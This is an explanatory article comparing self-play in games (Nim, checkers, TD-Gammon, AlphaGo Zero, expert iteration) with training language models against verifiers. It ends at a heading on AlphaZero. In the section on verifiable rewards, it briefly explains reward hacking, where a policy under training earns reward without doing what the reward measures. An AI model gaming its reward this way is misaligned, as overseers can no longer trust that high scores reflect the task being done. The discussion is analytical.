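# Self-play in games as a model for training AI against a verifier

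## Self-play, win conditions and verifiers

In self-play, a computer program generates its own training experience by playing against current or past copies of itself. Researchers developed the method on board games. Programs for checkers, backgammon, chess and Go became stronger by playing themselves, and nobody had to grade their play because the rules of the game determined who had won. DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at chess and Go this way.

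From 2023, many researchers expected language models, the systems behind chatbots, to improve in a similar way. A piece of text has no winner, so developers replaced the win with a verifier, which is any procedure that judges an output right or wrong. It can be an answer key for a mathematics problem, a test suite for a program, a proof checker, or a second trained model. Whether this substitution works depends on what role winning played in the games, and a game played with a handful of stones is enough to show most of that role.

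### Positions, moves and the end of a game

A position is a complete description of a game at one moment, including whose turn it is. A move leads from one position to another. A position that allows no further move is terminal, and the win condition is the rule that determines who has won in a terminal position.

Ferguson's lecture notes, *Game Theory*, start with the simplest class of such games. Two players alternate, both see the whole position, chance plays no part, and the game always ends after a finite number of moves with one winner and one loser. Backgammon is not in this class because it uses dice, and noughts and crosses is not because it can end in a draw.

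Those two are still two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the usual scoring for board games, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, and 0 at every move before the end.

Good play in a zero-sum game is defined exactly as following a minimax strategy, one whose worst-case result against any opponent is as good as possible. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) states the condition formally. If R₁ and R₂ are the two players' rewards, then R₁ = −R₂, and solving the game means finding a pair of strategies for which the highest result the first player can guarantee equals the lowest result to which the second player can hold the first.

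### Nim, solved from the last stone backwards

In a one-pile version of Nim, two players take turns removing one, two or three stones, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Ferguson solves the game "from the end back to the beginning".

An empty pile is lost for the player to move, because the opponent has just taken the last stone. With one, two or three stones left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With four, every legal move leaves one, two or three, so the position is lost. With five, six or seven, the player to move can leave four, so these positions are won. Eight is lost, because every move leaves five, six or seven.

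These steps follow a general procedure, which starts by labeling the terminal position as lost. It then labels a position as won if some move from it reaches a lost position, and as lost if every move from it reaches a won position. It repeats this labeling until no new labels appear.

| Stones left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move, if the last stone wins | lost | won | won | won | lost | won | won | won | lost |
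| Stones to take | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | – |
| Player to move, if the last stone loses | won | lost | won | won | won | lost | won | won | won |

*NIM Games*, a course handout from notes by William Gasarch, points out that the pattern of one loss and three wins repeats forever. A player who starts with 21 stones should therefore take one and leave 20, a multiple of four.

The win condition covers only the empty pile. Every other entry in the table follows from that condition and the legal moves, without expert opinion or records of past games. The last row shows how the entries depend on the win condition. If whoever takes the last stone loses, the only change to Ferguson's procedure is to label the empty pile as a win for the player to move. All the other labels then shift by one place, and the player who starts with 21 stones loses against good play instead of being able to force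 a win.

### Policy, value, search and self-play

A policy assigns probabilities to the possible next moves. A very bad policy for Nim picks a legal move at random, so with five stones left, it takes one, two or three stones with a probability of one third each.

The value of a position is the result a player can expect from it, which depends on both sides' policies. The table gives values under best play, and these change if both players move at random. With four stones left, the player to move then wins one game in three, although the table marks the position as lost. With five stones left, the player to move wins five games in nine, although the table marks the position as won.

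Search means working out what follows from a move before making it. A player with five stones who takes one leaves the opponent with four. A random player wins from four stones a third of the time, so taking one stone wins two thirds of the time. Taking two or three wins only half the time. A player who compares these win rates takes one stone, which is the correct move. This single step of search finds the winning move from every winning position up to seven stones, even though the win rates came from players who moved at random.

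This example shows the basic steps of self-play. A policy plays against itself, and the win condition determines who wins each game. The results give an estimate of each position's value, and a little search over those values produces a better policy, which can then play against itself. Nim doesn't need self-play, because anyone can write out the full table of values. But backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ positions, and a program can visit only a tiny fraction of them. Programs for large games therefore use a value network, a neural network that estimates how likely the player is to win from an unfinished position.

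The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that one program can play both sides of a symmetric zero-sum game with the same policy if it flips the position to the other side's point of view. This turns the two-player problem into an ordinary one with a single learner. According to the survey, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone, in zero-sum games where both players see everything. But it can cycle between strategies and produce policies that an opponent easily exploits when the game has hidden information or the players' interests are not strictly opposed.

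### How a language model is made

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The model reads the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model to give higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) states the objective formally as maximising the sum of the logarithms of those tokens' probabilities. The pretrained model is already a policy in the sense used for Nim, since it assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. It learned this policy from human writing, whereas a game program that starts from random moves has no such starting point.

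Developers then usually train the model on worked examples of good answers. After that they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earned more. *What Broke & Why* (2026) separates two sources of reward. One is a reward model, trained on human preferences, which scores answers. The other is a fixed program that computes the score, for example by comparing a number with the answer key or by running tests on code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the second source, so the model earns reward for outputs that an automatic checker accepts.

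A fixed program is attractive partly because it takes almost no compute to run and partly because it is easier to trust than a reward model. The program returns the same score every time, whereas a reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy under training tends to find the places where the approximation fails. Researchers call this reward hacking: earning the training reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *What Broke & Why* also states plainly that this approach requires a task that a program can check, which mostly rules out open-ended helpfulness.

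RLVR fits the vocabulary of games well. *DéjàQ* (2026) describes each token as a move and the position as the problem plus everything the model has written so far. When the model stops, the checker returns a reward of 1 or 0. Training raises the average reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference policy. The model may write pages of reasoning before its answer, but *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) notes that the reward typically depends only on the final answer. A reward given once, for the end result, is called an outcome reward.

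One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), does without a value network. It has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the attempts. If two attempts out of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. In its simplest form, the algorithm makes every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely, regardless of what each token contributed.

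RLVR quickly went from a marginal technique to a central one. Willison (2025), a programmer who reviews the subject every year, dates the change to September 2024, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. By the end of 2025, the researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison, described RLVR as the "de facto new major stage" of training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls it the method of choice for drawing out reasoning, and reports that developers have since extended it to tasks that a program can only partly check, by having a model grade answers against a written list of criteria.

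### A checked sum beside the Nim table

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24, and the answer key lists 408. In one attempt, it writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, adds them to get 408, and earns a reward of 1. In another, it writes 58 for the second product, gets 398, and earns 0. In a third, it gets both products wrong, writing 350 and 58, but the errors cancel, so the total is 408 and it earns 1.

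The checker judged all three answers correctly, but training on these rewards discourages the correct first line of the second attempt and encourages both mistakes in the third. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attributes this to the signal in RLVR, which is a single number at the end that shows whether an attempt succeeded or failed "rather than where it went wrong".

A single game of Nim is no more informative than that. A player with six stones who takes one has made a mistake, because the opponent can win from five. If the opponent then makes a mistake too, the first player may still win and receive +1 for the whole game, including the mistake. The table avoids this problem because it covers every legal move from every position, and the ending rule determines the result of each line of play.

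Nobody can build such a table for text, because a model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step and an attempt may run to many thousands of steps. Go is also far too large for a table, but with text the labels would also be uninformative. In the second attempt, the model writes that 17 × 4 is 58. The Nim procedure would still label the position at that point won, because the model can correct the mistake and finish with 408, and there is no opponent to exploit it. As long as there is room to go on writing, every unfinished attempt is "won" in this sense, so the label doesn't distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

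The chance that this particular model will reach the right answer from this point does vary. It is a value under a given policy, like a random player's one-in-three chance of winning from four stones, and it changes as the model changes. Process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of reasoning, are one attempt to supply a number of this kind.

The win condition also covers more cases than the answer key. The Nim rule applies to a pile of any size, including piles nobody has played. An answer key covers only the questions for which someone has supplied an answer, which is why the definition in *Reinforcement Pre-Training* begins with a set of question-answer pairs.

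Finally, winning at Nim means taking the last stone, so a program that has learned to take it has learned to win. A matching number, by contrast, is only evidence that the model multiplied correctly, and in the third attempt that evidence is misleading. Similarly, a program that passes its tests may still fail on an input that the tests left out.

### The question and the main answers to it

Programs became strong at games through search and through practice against a fixed rule. Will practice against a verifier also make them strong at mathematics, programming and other work?

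Some researchers expect a breakthrough like that of AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, with language models surpassing the best human experts wherever a good checker exists. David Silver, who played a central part in DeepMind's game programs, and Richard Sutton argue that systems should learn from their own experience instead of human knowledge (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*). Silver's new company hopes to reach superintelligence with the methods used in those programs (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Sceptics reply that games have exact rules and a ready-made opponent, so success in them is a poor guide to tasks that have neither.

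People also disagree about whether language models need search during training. In *Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the case for search by noting that AlphaGo's search proposed a better move at every turn, while a language model under simple reinforcement learning has to discover which of more than 100,000 tokens produced the right answer. Others think that checking final answers is enough if the model makes enough attempts. Some developers would extend the method to tasks a program can't check by replacing the verifier with a trained judge.

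## Checkers and backgammon: the first programs that learned by playing themselves

The earliest well-known game program that learned was a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM in the 1950s and described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). It learned much more from a count of the pieces on the board than from who won. It therefore only partly fits the comparison between games and verifiers, which assumes that game programs learned from who won.

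### Samuel's scoring polynomial

Checkers is too large for a table like the one for Nim. Samuel estimated that a complete search would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, so his program looked ahead only a few moves, usually at least three and never more than twenty. It scored the positions it reached and worked backwards, assuming it would pick the highest score on its own turns and the opponent would pick the lowest. This is the Nim procedure with estimated scores in place of the labels "won" and "lost".

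The score was a weighted sum, which Samuel called the scoring polynomial:

score = piece advantage + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₁₆x₁₆

Each x is the difference between the two sides on one feature of the position, such as how many squares a side can move to. Each c is a coefficient that sets how much that feature counts. The program learned the coefficients and chose its sixteen features from a list of 38 that Samuel had written. It never changed the piece-advantage term, in which a king counted one and a half times as much as an ordinary piece.

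### Rote learning, and Alpha against Beta

Samuel tried two ways of learning. In rote learning, the program stored positions from its games along with the scores its look-ahead had produced. If a later look-ahead of three moves ended in a stored position, that position's score already reflected three further moves, so the program effectively looked six moves ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions, it opened well and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated the program a better-than-average novice.

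Rote learning also had the same problem as unfinished sums, where every position counts as won. Two kings nearly always beat one, so almost every move in that ending leads to another won position, and the program had no basis for choosing a move that made progress. Samuel fixed this by reducing a score slightly for each move it was passed back through the tree, so the program preferred the quicker of two wins.

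The other method, learning by generalization, adjusted the coefficients. Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta, because his attempts to have a single player play both sides had been fairly unsuccessful. Alpha could change its coefficients after every move, while Beta kept the same ones for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's coefficients. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after three of these the program set Alpha's leading coefficient to zero to get Alpha out of a presumed dead end.

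During a game, Alpha learned from its own scores. Samuel wanted the score of the current position to match the score at the end of the most likely line of play. Suppose Alpha scored a position at 4, and at its next turn the look-ahead gave 10. The difference, which Samuel called delta, is 6, so the earlier score was probably too low, and the features that had raised it needed more weight relative to those that had lowered it. The program tracked how often the sign of each feature's contribution agreed with the sign of delta and set the coefficients accordingly.

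### Piece advantage in place of the win

Samuel pointed out a flaw in this kind of update in a footnote. Scores can agree with later scores without having anything to do with good play. If the program counted the squares on the board, every position would get the same score, delta would always be zero, and the program would have nothing to correct. Samuel guarded against this with the piece-advantage term. Captures change the score whatever the other coefficients are, so the program has to learn coefficients that make the remaining features anticipate captures.

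Samuel treated the sign of this term as "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". If he had reversed it, the program would have learned to play giveaway checkers, getting better at losing its pieces.

Winning affected the learning at only a few points. The program tested separately for the end of the game, when one side can't move, and it gave four times the usual weight to a delta large enough to indicate an almost certain win or loss. The result of a self-play game determined whether Beta took over Alpha's coefficients and whether Alpha got a black mark. Sometimes Samuel judged the result himself. In his second series of tests, he stopped long games after 70 moves and decided from the final position who was ahead. Most updates came from the middle of the game, where the only fixed part of the score was piece advantage. So this line of research included the rule for winning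 from the start, but the learning mostly aimed at a substitute that Samuel had chosen.

The method was unstable at first. In the first 28 games, at least twenty different features held the largest coefficient at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. The opponent's blunders also distorted the learning, because they raised Alpha's score and the update attributed the improvement to Alpha's earlier evaluation. Samuel made the changes smaller when delta was positive, brought in new features less often, and required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied it. In the next 28 games, Alpha won eighteen, lost four and drew six.

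By then the program played a better-than-average game, but it still couldn't win with two kings against one when the lone king sat in a double corner. The piece count is little help there because every sensible move keeps the stronger side ahead. That may explain the failure, although Samuel didn't test it.

### Samuel's turn to human games

Eight years later, Samuel had moved much of the training from self-play to records of human play. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) describes training on about 250,000 positions from master games. At each position, the program compared its preferred move with the master's and adjusted its evaluation. It could process 300 to 600 moves a minute this way, compared with about one a minute in actual games, and it no longer had to work out from its own scores which features deserved credit.

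He also replaced the weighted sum with signature tables, which assign a value to each combination of features. After training on more than 170,000 master moves, the tables ranked the master's move above about 74% of the alternatives, compared with 63% for the weighted sum. A version with the weighted sum drew five games and lost one against R. W. Nealey, the American blind checkers champion. The world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four of his games by mail against the program and drew one hurried game in person.

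Samuel wrote in a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), that even players below master level had found ways to lead his program into positions it played very badly. He called the program's improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of merit in the learning procedure.

### TD-Gammon and the reward at the end

Sutton (1988) described Samuel's update as an early example of temporal-difference learning, a more general method in which a program corrects a prediction by comparing it with its own next prediction. Sutton also proved that temporal-difference methods converge in special cases. Gerald Tesauro, an IBM researcher like Samuel, then applied the idea to backgammon.

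Gerald Tesauro trained his first strong backgammon program, a neural network called Neurogammon, on recorded expert games rather than through self-play. He gave it hand-made features that encoded expert concepts, and it won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), Tesauro compared Neurogammon with a network that learned from self-play.

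TD-Gammon's network takes a board position as input and passes it through a layer of intermediate "hidden" units. It has four outputs, which estimate the chances that White or Black will win normally or win a gammon, a victory worth double. During training, the network scores every legal move for the side to play and picks the best one. After each move, the following rule, called TD(λ), changes its weights:

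wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ₌₁ᵗ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇w Yₖ

- w is the list of weights, the adjustable numbers in the network.
- t is the current step of the game, and k runs over all the steps up to it.
- α is the learning rate, a small constant that keeps each change small.
- Yₜ is the network's estimate of the result from position t. For simplicity, the rule is written for a single output.
- ∇w Yₖ, the gradient, gives the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate for position k.
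- λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the correction reaches back to earlier positions.

Suppose the estimated chance of a White win rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after a move. The 0.1 difference means the earlier estimate was probably too low, so the rule raises it a little. With λ at 0.5, the rule adjusts the estimate one step further back half as strongly, and the one before that a quarter as strongly. With λ at 0, it adjusts only the 0.5 estimate.

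At the end of the game, the result z replaces the next estimate, so the correction depends on z minus the network's last estimate. The program receives a reward only at this point. Over many games, the results affect the estimates for final positions first, then those for earlier ones. Samuel's update compared scores similarly, but his scores were based on a piece count, while Tesauro's estimates are corrected to match who won.

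Tesauro started the network with random weights. Its first games were terrible and could last thousands of steps, compared with 50 or 60 in normal human play. Within a few thousand games, it had learned to hit exposed enemy pieces and protect its own, and it picked up subtler ideas after tens of thousands. The best network given only the raw board had 40 hidden units and trained for 200,000 games. It played about as well as Neurogammon, without expert games to copy or expert features.

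Tesauro then added Neurogammon's features to the self-play network, and this combination became TD-Gammon 1.0. The versions that played the experts were therefore not free of human knowledge. Version 2.0 had more training and also searched two moves deep. *The Neural Network That Mastered Backgammon*, a web history that relies on Wikipedia, puts the training of version 2.1 at 1.5 million games. The results against leading players, as Tesauro reports them, were:

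| Version | Opponents | Games | Net result | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 points | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | Top players at the 1992 World Cup | 38 | −7 points | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 point | −0.03 |

These samples are small for a game with dice, but expert analysis supported the results. Robertie, a former world champion, judged version 2.1 to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. Kit Woolsey, a top-ranked player, thought its judgment of positions was better than his, though he was still better on some technical points.

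TD-Gammon also corrected expert opinion on how to play certain opening rolls. For about thirty years, nearly all experts had played them by "slotting", which means exposing a piece for the chance to build a strong point. A program trained to imitate their games would have learned to slot, but TD-Gammon split the two pieces furthest back instead. After Robertie published the program's analysis in 1992, some top players tried the split and did well in tournaments, and slotting virtually disappeared.

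### Hill-climbing, and what backgammon itself contributed

In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) tested how much of this success came from temporal-difference learning by removing it and keeping the self-play. Their network had 3,980 weights, all initially zero. At each step, they added random noise to a copy of the current champion and had the two play a few games, in pairs with the same dice rolls for fairness. If the copy won clearly enough, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's. This method, called hill-climbing, makes small random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only wins and losses, without working out which moves mattered.

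After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. The best players from these experiments reached about 45%. When Pollack and Blair repeated the run ten times with their original schedule for making the contests stricter, only one player was competitive. All ten were competitive when the schedule was adjusted according to how often challengers were winning.

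They also compared self-play with training against a fixed opponent. Against a weak opponent, the program learned quickly at first and then tapered off. Against a strong one, it started very slowly because it hardly ever won. Self-play worked better than training against any fixed opponent they tried, because the program always faced an opponent of similar strength and had a roughly even chance of winning.

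Pollack and Blair concluded that temporal-difference learning had helped but was not essential, and that much of the success came from self-play and from backgammon itself. The dice keep producing new positions, so a program playing itself can't settle into repeating the same few lines. Games can't end in a draw, so two cautious copies can't draw forever. A lead is also rarely safe. When their champion played itself, each side's chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85% as long as the two sides' pieces could still block or hit each other. Nearly every move could therefore affect the result, which gave the program something to learn from.

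Tesauro had already made part of this argument in 1995. He noted that the dice widen the range of positions seen in training, and that pieces move only forward unless hit, so even random play eventually ends in a win for one side. Without a guaranteed ending, a beginner program might repeat the same positions endlessly and never receive a reward. The dice also smooth out the values the program has to learn, so a small change in the position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly.

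Tesauro replied to Pollack and Blair in a commentary in the same journal issue. They write that he clarified how his 1992 networks compared with PUBEVAL and that he "differs somewhat" from their conclusions. The comparison had been unclear because Tesauro's early tests used another program's algorithm to play the final race, while Pollack and Blair's hill-climbing network had to play the endgame itself, which it did poorly.

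The experiment is good evidence that backgammon is unusually easy to learn by self-play. It doesn't show that hill-climbing could have matched TD-Gammon, and Pollack and Blair explicitly didn't claim that it could. Their player was far weaker than the version of TD-Gammon that nearly matched Robertie, which had a better learning rule but also expert features and search. Nobody in this exchange separated the effects of the learning rule, the features and the search at that level.

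Chess and Go lack these advantages. Tesauro expected self-play in those games to need another source of variety, such as random starting positions or some randomness in choosing moves. He also thought that a program that judged positions by a simple sum over pieces and their locations might play them worse than a beginner, although such a sum had taken his backgammon network past beginner level early in training. AlphaZero later learned both games by self-play, running a search before every move of its training games.

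## AlphaGo, AlphaZero and expert iteration: how search trains a network

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, each trying to control more of the board. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and a game lasts around 150 moves. Chess programs could look ahead and score positions using expert-designed features, but nobody had found a good way to score a Go position, and until 2015 the best Go programs played only at strong amateur level.

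Those programs used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations and visits the promising ones more often. To judge a position, they used rollouts, which play the game out to the end with fast, weak moves, and recorded who won. In Nim, the win rates of similar random games were enough to find a winning move, but Go needs an enormous number of rollouts, and weak moves poorly predict how strong players would continue.

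### AlphaGo: human games, then self-play, then search

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo. DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict human players' moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network correctly predicted 57% of the moves in games it had not seen.

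A copy of this network then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The update made every move by the winner more likely and every move by the loser less likely. The simplest form of GRPO does the same to the tokens in right and wrong answers. The new network beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. A separate value network then learned to predict the winner from 30 million self-play positions, each from a different game.

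During a match, AlphaGo's search used the policy network to decide which moves to examine. To evaluate the positions it reached, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout. The policy network trained to imitate humans guided the search better than the one improved by self-play, although the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas training to win favors the single best one. So in 2016, self-play contributed to the search mainly through the value network.

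AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015, it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, the first time a program had defeated a professional on the full-sized board. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. For that version, DeepMind trained the value network on fast games that AlphaGo had played with its search, and repeated this several times. DeepMind trained the next program, AlphaGo Zero, entirely by repeating this kind of process.

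### One simulation in AlphaGo Zero

Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero that October, explaining that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a program that starts with random weights and trains without any human games. A single network replaces AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks. It takes in the current board, the seven previous boards and whose turn it is, and outputs a probability for every move and a value v between −1 and 1, which estimates the result for the player to move.

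Before each move in its training games, the program runs 1,600 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and goes down the tree, and at each position it takes the move with the highest score under a rule called PUCT:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(Σ N) / (1 + N(a))

- P(a) is the prior, the probability the network gave move a when the search first reached this position.
- N(a) is the number of simulations that have taken move a from this position, and Σ N is the total for all its moves.
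- Q(a) is the average value of the positions that those simulations reached.
- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

The rule favours moves with a low visit count, a high probability and a high value (Silver et al., 2018). The second term is a bonus that shrinks each time the search takes the move. At first the priors dominate, so the search mostly tries moves the network rates as probable. As visits accumulate, the average values matter more, and the search can choose a different move from the one the network rated most probable.

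The simulation continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, called a leaf. The network evaluates the leaf once, giving its value and priors for its moves. AlphaGo Zero uses no rollouts. If the game is over at the leaf, the search uses the result under the game's rules instead of the network's value.

In the last step, the backup, the program retraces its path from the leaf, adds one to each move's visit count and includes the leaf's value in each move's average. Because Go is zero-sum, the value changes sign from one move to the next.

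### A position worked by hand

Suppose a position has three legal moves, the search has run 100 simulations from it, and c is 1. The square root of 100 is 10, so each move's bonus is 10 times its prior, divided by one more than its number of visits.

| Move | Prior | Average value | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 25 | 6 / 26 = 0.231 | 0.331 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 70 | 3 / 71 = 0.042 | 0.342 |
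| C | 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 1 / 6 = 0.167 | 0.167 |

The next simulation takes move B, which scores slightly higher than A. The network gave A a higher probability, but the positions after B have had better evaluations, and this outweighs A's larger bonus.

B can lose its lead after a single visit. If the new leaf has a value of −0.5 for the player choosing here, B's average falls from 0.300 to 0.289 and its score to 0.331. A's score rises to 0.332 because its bonus grows slightly with the total number of visits, so the search returns to A. If B's average stays at 0.3 instead, the search visits B eight more times before it returns to A.

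Move C has had only five visits, and its bonus is still four times B's. A move with a prior of exactly zero would get no bonus, so the search could miss it even if it were good. Silver and colleagues prevent this in training games by mixing random noise into the priors at the current position, with a weight of 25%. The search can then try any move and still abandon the bad ones.

### The training target and the loss

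When the simulations finish, the program uses the visit counts to choose its move. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it picks each move with probability proportional to its visit count, which keeps the games varied. After that, it always plays the most visited move.

The visits also provide a training target for the network's predictions. In the example, dividing the visits by 100 gives a target of 0.25 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.05 for C. The network had predicted 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so training should move probability from A to B. The program stores each position with this target and adds the result once the game is over.

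The network then learns from a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

- z is the result of the game for the player to move, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
- v is the network's value for the position.
- π(a) is the search target for move a, and p(a) is the network's probability for it.
- θ is the list of the network's weights. The last term discourages large weights, and k is only 0.0001.

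If the network estimated the position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If the player lost, it is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The second term is 1.09 with the network's current probabilities and would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if those probabilities matched the target.

The result affects only the first term directly. Even if the player loses, training still makes B more likely in this position, because the search preferred it. The defeat lowers the network's value for the position, which shifts the visit counts in later searches. AlphaGo's earlier self-play stage learned only from the result, whereas a 200-move game gives AlphaGo Zero 200 separate search targets in addition to the single result.

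### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed the same method independently and called it expert iteration. The expert is a slow search, and the apprentice is a fast network. One round has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position and records which moves it prefers.
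3. The apprentice trains to predict those preferences.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's search in the next round.

They compare the apprentice to human intuition and the expert to deliberate reasoning. The book *Learning to Play* (2026) makes a similar comparison but adds that nobody knows how closely these programs resemble human thought.

An apprentice that only imitates an expert can't become better than that expert. The expert's lead over the apprentice therefore limits how much each round can improve the apprentice, and the actual improvement depends on how much of that lead the apprentice learns. If the search only reproduces the network's own move probabilities, the training targets equal the priors and training changes nothing.

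A search with wrong values can even make the network worse. In the worked example, if the average values are correct, a player who follows the priors gets 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.15 on average, and one who follows the search target gets 0.235, so learning the target is an improvement. But if the search overestimated B and its true value is −0.1, the priors give 0.03 and the target gives −0.045, so the network would play worse after learning the target.

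The method therefore needs values accurate enough for the search to find better moves more often than worse ones. When the network starts from random weights, simulations near the end of a game help because they reach finished positions, which the rules score exactly. Each finished game also helps by correcting the values of the positions that led to it.

Anthony and colleagues tested the two parts of the loop on a small, 9-by-9 board of Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides. They first trained a network to imitate plain MCTS with 10,000 simulations per move. The final network won 87 of 162 games against that search without looking ahead, so it had learned almost everything it could by imitating it. They then used a trained network to guide the same kind of search. The guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one, whereas plain search with twice as many simulations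 won only 56%. The expert (the guided search) was now stronger than the apprentice (the network), so another round of training could begin.

The search's visit counts are also useful for training. Anthony and colleagues trained one network to predict only the move the search chose and another to predict the share of visits each move received. Both predicted the chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the network trained on visit shares was about 50 points stronger on the Elo scale, which converts results between players into ratings. When two moves are nearly equal, their visit shares are similar, so confusing them is penalized only slightly in training. The shares also include information about the moves the search rejected, which later searches can use. This may also explain why AlphaGo's human-trained network guided its search so well, since it too spread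 its predictions over several plausible moves.

They also compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, the algorithm behind AlphaGo's self-play stage, which learns from wins and losses without searching. Both methods started from the same network, and the results were averages of five runs. Expert iteration improved steadily and produced stronger networks for the same number of network evaluations. The researchers attribute the steady improvement to the search, which considers several replies to each move and so doesn't produce plans that work against only one opponent.

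The researchers' final Hex program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when each ran 10,000 simulations. It still won 59.3% when MoHex ran 100,000. The researchers couldn't get a copy of a stronger version of MoHex, so they did not claim to have the best Hex program. AlphaGo Zero used the same method in Go, a harder game, with about 100,000 times as much computation.

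### Elo with and without search

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

During this run, the program also rediscovered much of what human players know. After three hours, it captured stones greedily, like a beginner. After 19 hours, its play showed the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. It also found several standard corner sequences and later favored variations that professionals did not know. But it was slow to learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences that humans learn early.

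The second run used a network twice as deep, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used the same kind of network and training algorithm but started from human games and kept AlphaGo's hand-made features and rollouts. Master had already won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

To measure the effect of search, the researchers also ran AlphaGo Zero's network without search in a tournament, where it always played the move with the highest probability. The other programs had five seconds per move.

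| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The paper equates a gap of 200 points with a 75% chance of winning. Search added 2,130 points, which corresponds to odds of more than 100,000 to one. Nobody could measure such odds in direct games, so the 2,130-point figure depends on a chain of results among programs of intermediate strength.

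Even without search, the network came within 90 points of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui using search and 176 graphics processors. The network had learned much of what the search could find. But even after 29 million games, it was far weaker alone than with search, and AlphaGo Zero was superhuman only when it used both.

Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when calculating these ratings because results among related programs alone would have produced unrealistically high ratings. Even a highly rated program can lose to some opponents, and researchers later found unusual opponents that beat superhuman Go programs.

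Part of the lead over AlphaGo Lee came from network design, not from learning without human games. When the researchers trained different network designs on the same data, a more modern design added over 600 points, and combining policy and value in one network added about 600 more. A fairer test of human data compared two networks of the same design, one trained on human games and the other through self-play. The human-trained network predicted professional moves better, with 54.3% correct compared with 49.0%, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

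### AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go

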